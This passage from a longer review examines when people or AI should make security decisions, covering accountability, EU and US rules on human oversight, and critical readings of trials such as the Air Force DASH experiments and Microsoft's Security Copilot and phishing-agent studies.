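So far we have considered only whether a person or an AI is more likely to be right. Many people would say the most important reason for having a person decide is that someone must answer for the decision. Ndichu and colleagues list ethical accountability among analysts' contributions, along with knowledge of context and the ability to recognise new threats. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn can create a "responsibility gap", because nobody controls their behaviour closely enough to be fairly blamed for it.

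This is a strong argument for having an identifiable person in charge, but a weaker one for having that person approve every decision. The nine analysts at the supercomputing centre would have had only seconds for each alert. An analyst who clicked "approve" at that rate would take the blame without any real control. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. Responsibility is fairer when the person has the time, information and authority to decide differently. A manager can also take responsibility for a rule, such as which accounts the software may lock and for how long, without seeing each case.

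The law sometimes decides whether a person must be involved, regardless of whether people or AI would be more accurate. The EU's data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone, with some exceptions. This restriction might cover automatically barring a passenger from flying, but it usually wouldn't cover blocking a suspicious network address. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires people to be able to oversee and override high-risk AI systems, though it exempts military ones. The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. What counts as appropriate depends on the situation, so the directive doesn't require a person to make every decision.

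Rules that require people to make certain decisions can reduce accuracy. If software were right on 99 per cent of a type of decision and people on 95 per cent, requiring people to decide would add 40 mistakes per 1,000. A society may reasonably accept the extra mistakes when the decision is whether to fire on an aircraft, but they are harder to justify when a company is filtering spam.

The need for speed is often a reason to let AI act without waiting for a person's approval. In 2003 the Slammer worm infected about 90 per cent of the vulnerable computers on the internet within ten minutes. A SOC where alerts wait an hour for an analyst could not have stopped it if the analyst had to approve the response. The US directive makes some allowance for this by waiving its extra review by senior officials for certain supervised systems that defend ships and bases against very fast or very large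 attacks.

How much speed matters depends on what happens if the software is wrong. It should act without waiting when

chance of an attack × cost of waiting > chance of a false alarm × cost of acting wrongly

Suppose waiting an hour during a real intrusion does as much harm as losing 1,000 minutes of work, and disconnecting a healthy server loses 60 minutes. The software should then disconnect the server immediately if the chance of an intrusion is above about 6 per cent. In the earlier example, that chance was 24 per cent after one burst of alerts, so the software shouldn't wait for the analyst, who can reconnect the server later if the alarm was false. If acting wrongly did as much harm as losing 100,000 minutes, the chance would have to be above 99 per cent. Mistakenly shooting down an airliner does more harm than that and can't be undone, so an air battle manager has good reason to insist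 on deciding personally, provided there is time to look at the evidence.

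## What trials of human-AI teams in security have found

Learning to defer is meant to help people and software get more right together than either would alone, which researchers call complementarity. To test for it, a trial needs scores for the person alone, the AI alone and the team. Suppose analysts catch 80 per cent of attacks by themselves and 88 per cent with an AI system's help. The system has helped them, but if it catches 92 per cent by itself, the analysts are letting through attacks that it had caught. Most trials in security lack at least one of the three scores.

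### Results from many fields

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment had measured all three scores. To compare tasks as different as classifying birds and spotting fake hotel reviews, the researchers expressed each result as Hedges' g. Apart from a correction for small samples, this is

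g = (team's average score − comparison group's average score) / standard deviation of the scores

The teams scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations lower than the better of the person or the AI working alone (95 per cent confidence interval 0.39 to 0.07 lower). If the standard deviation is 10 points, the teams scored 6.4 points above people alone and 2.3 points below the better of the two.

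The shortfall came from decision tasks, in which people choose from a fixed set of options and the teams scored 0.27 below the better of the two. On creation tasks, such as writing a text, the teams scored 0.19 above it, but this gain rests on only 34 results and could be due to chance. In security work, closing an alert or clearing a bag is a decision task, while writing up an incident is a creation task.

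It mattered even more who was better to begin with. When people alone beat the AI alone, the team beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, the team fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design and equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
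| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

A review is either fake or genuine, so overruling the AI helps only if the person is right more than half the times they do it. Per 100 reviews, the AI alone got 27 wrong and the team got 31 wrong, so people must have overruled the AI wrongly four more times than they did so rightly. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI, but they didn't test this.

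In more than 95 per cent of the systems studied, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Those teams beat the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.22 on average, but this is weak evidence because there were so few results.

The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI. In Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), *AutoAnalysis*, AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. By 26 October 2026 they had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. Teams beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 without the most unusual experiments. Only 171 results included a score for the AI alone, so the rest can't show whether there was complementarity.

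Teams that divided the task between person and AI did better than teams that didn't. This fits earlier, tentative evidence from three experiments, but Vaccaro and colleagues call the finding exploratory because the experiments also differed in other ways. They checked the agents' work on samples of only 30 papers. They included only peer-reviewed experiments, so most of the AI systems are probably older than the ones people use now. If the pattern holds, better AI will make complementarity harder when a person has the final say, because the AI will more often be the stronger of the two.

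When a law or policy requires a person to decide, an employer can't let the AI decide alone. It then makes sense to ask whether the AI helps the person, and which way of working together helps most.

### Battle plans in seconds

The US Air Force has run a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Software companies build planning tools for air battle managers, who test them in a simulated conflict. The Air Force reported that in the first experiment, in the summer of 2025, AI made planning seven times as fast without adding mistakes.

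In the DASH 2 experiment, two companies' tools had to match weapons to targets, as in the interceptor problem, and each produced more than 6,000 options. Breaking Defense reports that people produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. (A course of action is a planned sequence of steps, with the forces assigned to each, that staff propose to a commander.) The tools were therefore about 400 times as fast per plan.

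The official release, by Henley, describes the software as "on par with human performance". But some of the AI's plans had the subtle faults mentioned earlier, and Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, told reporters that people would have to keep checking them for the foreseeable future. Both accounts can be true, because people also make plans that don't work, though the release gives no figure for how often they did. It mentions a tool whose recommendations were valid 70 per cent of the time, and estimates that one change to its algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 per cent.

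DASH 2 ended with demonstrations that compared crews working with the tools to crews working without them, which is the right way to test whether the tools help. But the published figures measure the tools' output, and Henley gives no scores for the crews that used the tools.

DASH 3 took place in September 2025, with American, Canadian and British operators. Six companies and an Air Force team built tools that produced complete courses of action, including supporting aircraft, fuel and routes. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, and that the tools took less than a minute. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans were viable and valid.

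### The best tool against typical crews

The 97 per cent is the score of the best of several tools, while the 48 per cent describes people in general. Picking the tool with the highest score inflates the result, because that tool is likely to have been lucky. If seven tools each produced viable plans 80 per cent of the time, and judges rated 30 plans from each, the highest score would average about 89 per cent. Luck of this size can't explain the gap between 48 and 97, but nobody can work out how much it contributed, because the release gives no sample sizes. It also gives no score for the best crew or the typical tool.

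Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, mentioned other caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers deliberately stressed the participants and gave them an hour to solve problems outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The real performance data are classified, so everyone used unfamiliar substitutes.

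People and software both received about 20 pages of briefing documents, and people forgot or misremembered parts of them. The company behind the best tool had reorganised all the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form the software could use. The tool's time of less than a minute excludes this preparation, which must have taken hours. Some of the gap is therefore due to memory and preparation, and a crew with equally well-organised reference tables might have done much better than 48 per cent.

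Even the best tool handled only the production of courses of action, which is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of planning. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

DASH 3 compared people alone with AI alone, but Henley reports no score for people using the tools, so the comparison can't show complementarity. A crew that plans poorly may still be useful for checking plans. Suppose a crew reviews 100 plans from the best tool, three of which won't work. The crew catches two of the three but also rejects a tenth of the good plans. It approves about 87 good plans and one bad one, so about 99 per cent of the approved plans are viable, up from 97. Losing ten good plans hardly matters when the tool can replace them in minutes. A score for people using the tools would show whether real crews check this well.

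### The Air Force trials of 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force linked three kinds of tool in an experiment called MASH. One recommended options for dealing with a target, another ranked the available weapons and other capabilities, and the third added the support they would need. In Henley (2026), *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, said that one tasking had taken Sochia's team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that with the tool they could finish five or six.

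This comparison of people using AI with people alone is one officer's account. The team had also practised for a week while the developers improved the tools. Ohlund told DefenseScoop, in *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, that the analysis was still going on and that early trends showed much faster decisions.

Accuracy is also a harder question than speed when tools rely on one another's output. If each of three tools is right 90 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, all three are right only 73 per cent of the time. The published accounts of MASH don't include the share of plans that were viable.

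Another DASH followed in July 2026. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports that the Air Force Research Laboratory measured crews in baseline runs and again in runs with the companies' tools. Elizabeth Frost, who led the laboratory's part, concluded that a well-designed human-machine team can free up an operator's mental resources. The release gives no numbers for speed, accuracy or workload. Comparing the two sets of runs could show how much the tools help people, but testing for complementarity would also require a run by the software alone.

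### Forecasts of an attacker's moves

*Bounded Reasoning* (Aref, Wei and Mandayam, 2026) reports on a much smaller problem in much more detail. In the experiment, 80 online workers from software and IT services defended a simulated cloud system, drawn as an attack graph with six points. In each of 40 rounds, the player chose one point to protect while a program chose one to attack. The attack succeeded only if the player had picked a different point. The program learned by trial and error, choosing mostly at random in the first ten rounds and mostly using what it had learned in the last ten.

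All the players saw a table of payoffs and the result of each round. For forty of them, the graph's arrows also showed forecasts that a model had calculated from the attacker's likely moves. The forecasts came without a recommendation about what to do.

Players with forecasts protected an average of 85.9 per cent of the data, compared with 85.3 per cent for players without them. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.33).

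The scoring left little room for a bigger difference. Only one point could fall in each round, so even a player who guessed wrong every time kept everything stored at the other five. If all six points held the same amount of data, the worst possible score would be 83.3 per cent. A player who picked at random against an attacker who also picked at random would average

1 − 5/6 × 1/6 = 86.1 per cent

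because five attacks in six would succeed and each would cost a sixth of the data on average. The real attacker became more deliberate, so random defence would have done worse than this later in the game. Still, it shows that a score of 86 per cent on this scale is no sign of a good defence.

The share of data lost is a better measure of the forecasts' effect than the share protected. Players with forecasts lost 14.1 per cent of the data and players without them lost 14.7 per cent, so losses were about 4 per cent smaller in relative terms with forecasts. The confidence interval runs from losses about 4 per cent larger to about 13 per cent smaller, so the experiment can't rule out a reduction big enough to matter to a security manager.

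With 40 players in each group, Aref and colleagues had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 0.63 standard deviations. They observed a difference of 0.22. If that were the true effect, they would detect it only about one time in six with groups of this size. They estimate that detecting an effect of 0.3 would take about 175 players per group.

The players also weren't assigned to groups at random. The researchers posted two tasks on the same morning, and workers joined whichever one they accepted. Players with forecasts finished sooner, with a median of 255 seconds compared with 342. The forecasts may have helped them decide or made them think less, or the two tasks may have attracted different people.

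This game comes closer than the Air Force experiments to having all three scores, because two automated defenders faced the same attacker. The software did best in rounds 11 to 20, and people did best in the other three quarters of the game. In the last ten rounds, players with forecasts came first, players without them second and the software last. But the gaps were small, and Aref and colleagues treat these comparisons as descriptive. The automated defenders were also a weak benchmark for the humans, because they had to learn the game within the same 40 rounds and initially chose at random 90 per cent of the time.

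After a successful defence, people protected the same point again about 27 to 36 per cent of the time, compared with 8 to 13 per cent after a failure and the 17 per cent expected by chance. The software did not show this pattern. An attacker who noticed it could return to the point that had just fallen.

### A chatbot for security analysts

Microsoft has run most of the randomised trials of AI assistants for security staff, and it sells the assistant it tested. In *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security Whitepaper* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024), 147 security professionals and 149 novices investigated two simulated attacks. Half of each group could use Security Copilot, a language model built into Microsoft's security software.

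Professionals with Copilot scored 9.74 out of 15 on multiple-choice questions, compared with 9.07 for those without. Nearly all of this 7 per cent improvement came from questions about what the attackers' scripts did. Scores hardly differed on questions about the incident and how to respond. After adjusting for accuracy, Copilot cut the professionals' time by an estimated 23 per cent overall, but those using it took 26 per cent longer on the response task. Copilot often needed more than 20 seconds to open, which mattered most on a short task.

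Novices gained more, and scored 35 per cent higher with Copilot than without. Those who used it believed it had saved them 38 minutes, but the group without it took only five minutes longer. Some people in that group had given up and guessed, so the five-minute difference understates the benefit. Even so, people's estimates of the time an assistant saves them are evidently no substitute for measuring it.

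Participants also wrote a summary of the incident, and a language model counted how many of 15 key facts each summary contained:

| | Without Copilot | With Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 4.67 | 6.95 |
| Novices | 5.89 | 10.61 |

Copilot helped both groups, but the novices' summaries contained more of the facts than the professionals' did. Participants could paste in Copilot's summary or rewrite it. Perhaps novices pasted and professionals rewrote, in which case the novices' score mostly reflects Copilot's work. Scoring Copilot's unedited summaries would have tested this and shown how well the AI performed alone, which the study didn't report. The researchers also didn't ask the language model that graded the summaries to check for false claims, so a summary with invented details could have received full marks.

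None of the participants had their usual tools, so the measured benefit could be larger than it would be in a working SOC. Ndichu and colleagues class this trial as vendor evidence, which ranks below peer-reviewed tests with working analysts. They found very few such tests.

Other vendor results are similar. In Bono and Xu (2024), *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*, administrators with Copilot were 35 per cent more accurate and took 30 per cent less time. In a benchmark promoted by Dropzone AI, which sells investigation software, analysts with AI finished two scenarios 45 and 61 per cent faster, according to IT Brief UK. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (2024) covers organisations' live operations rather than a test. Adopting Copilot was associated with a 30 per cent shorter average time to resolve an incident, but the organisations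 may have hired analysts or bought other software at the same time. All of these studies compare people using AI with people who don't, and none reports how the AI performed alone.

### An agent that closes phishing reports

The most informative trial so far also comes from Microsoft. Employees of large companies report hundreds or thousands of suspicious emails a week, most of them harmless. Microsoft sells an AI agent that closes the reports it considers harmless and passes the rest to an analyst. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), 167 professional analysts each judged 25 real emails. One group worked without AI. Another saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it had flagged at the front of the queue. A third group got the emails in the same order without knowing that an AI had chosen it.

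The agent had made no mistakes on the emails in the trial, so Bono added some by changing its verdicts and giving false reasons. Each queue contained five phishing emails. The altered verdicts flagged four of them, missed one and wrongly flagged one harmless email. This was about as accurate as the agent had been in larger internal tests.

Analysts judged the whole queue, and Bono then calculated the result if they had seen only the flagged emails. He doesn't compare this with the agent alone, but the agent's own scores follow from the design:

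| | Flagged emails that were phishing | Phishing emails caught | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts alone | 42% | 79% | 0.53 |
| Analysts with a perfect agent | 100% | 88% | 0.93 |
| Perfect agent alone | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Analysts with an imperfect agent | 88% | 70% | 0.77 |
| Imperfect agent alone | 80% | 80% | 0.80 |

The team's F1 score was far higher than that of analysts alone, but slightly lower than that of the agent alone. When the agent was perfect, analysts could only lower the score, because every flag they rejected was correct. When it was imperfect, they could improve the result by rejecting false flags. They rejected 46 per cent of these, but also 12 per cent of the correct flags, of which there were four times as many. On average, they removed 0.46 false alarms per queue and let through 0.48 phishing emails that the agent had caught.

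That is a poor trade-off when a missed attack does more harm than a false alarm. The trial's pay scheme gave analysts four points for recognising a phishing email and one for recognising a harmless one, and by that measure their review lost about four times as many points as it gained.

Analysts may still have something to add. Those in the trial came from outside Microsoft and worked from screenshots and text files, so they probably knew little about the people who had received the emails. An in-house analyst might know that the finance department uses an odd-looking invoicing site. The agent's mistakes were also artificial, and its real ones may be easier or harder to spot.

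The trial also shows automation bias. When the agent had wrongly cleared a phishing email, analysts who saw its verdict missed the email 46 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for analysts without AI. Bono concludes that having analysts look at emails the agent has cleared brings little benefit, which follows if they see the verdict first.

An organisation could instead have analysts judge cleared emails without seeing the AI's output, but this would take a lot of work. Each queue had 20 cleared emails, one of them phishing. Analysts without AI wrongly flagged 35 per cent of harmless emails and spent about 2.4 minutes on each harmless email. (The paper gives these times in seconds, but they are almost certainly minutes, because nobody could open an email's files and judge them in two seconds.) At that rate, catching each extra phishing email would take about an hour and produce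 eight false alarms. Checking only a sample would take much less work.

The agent's clearest benefit was saving labour. With about 12 per cent of emails malicious, as in the original sample, analysts with a perfect agent found 6.5 times as many phishing emails per minute as analysts alone. With an imperfect agent and 20 per cent malicious, they found 3.1 times as many. In both cases, about 83 per cent of the improvement came from not having to read the emails the agent had closed, and the rest from seeing its verdicts and reasons.

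An AI agent working alone can also do well at investigating full security incidents. In tests reported in *SIR-Bench* (2026), an agent recognised 97.1 per cent of 475 real incidents and dismissed 73.4 per cent of 319 false alarms. The paper compares this with general estimates that experienced analysts under time pressure recognise 85 to 90 per cent of real incidents and dismiss 70 to 80 per cent of false alarms. This comparison is loose because no analysts worked on the same cases. The tests did not include any human-AI teams.

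### What analysts ask language models

Trials assign people a task, so they don't show what analysts would choose to use a tool for. Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs in the SOC*, studied 3,090 questions that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire asked GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts could use the model however they liked, but it had no access to the company's systems.

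The analysts mostly asked the model what a command did or had it improve a piece of writing, in conversations of one to three questions. They rarely asked it to decide whether an alert was a real attack. According to CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study*, analysts preferred to get evidence and context so they could decide for themselves. Singh and colleagues therefore recommend that assistants put evidence ahead of recommendations.

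That preference may have had a lot to do with the tool, since a model that can't see the network has little basis for a verdict on an alert, and trusting a 2023 model's verdict would have been unwise. The analysts were also volunteers, and a few of them asked most of the questions. The study had no comparison group and didn't measure performance, so it shows that some analysts found the model useful enough to keep using, but not whether it made them faster or more accurate.

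Newer systems can look up information themselves. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI agent that researchers built for a working SOC, where they also worked as analysts and observed how their colleagues used it. It also describes an earlier experiment on writing incident summaries, with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries that a language model wrote alone often left out critical details or contained errors. When analysts and the model wrote them together, the analysts had less work and the summaries were more readable and consistent. Here the team seemed to do better than the AI alone, and writing summaries is the kind of creation task where Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis also found the best results.

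### Explosives detection at airports

Airport screeners have worked with automated detection for longer than SOC analysts have worked with language models. In 2018, Nicole Hättenschwiler, Adrian Schwaninger and colleagues tested software for detecting explosives in X-ray images of cabin bags, with screeners from two international airports. Some screeners worked without the software. Others saw its alarms on the screen and decided for themselves whether to clear the bag. In a third arrangement, screeners couldn't overrule the alarms.

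Experienced screeners were already good at finding complete bombs, so the software helped them only with explosive material that had no wires or detonator attached. It helped screeners with less than a year in the job find both. Detection was best when screeners could not overrule the software's alarms, though this led to slightly more false alarms. Screeners who could overrule the alarms sometimes dismissed correct ones, as people did with the phishing agent.

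The experiment compared screeners alone with two kinds of human-AI team. Using the software alone would not have been realistic, because a checkpoint also has to find guns and knives, which the software did not search for.
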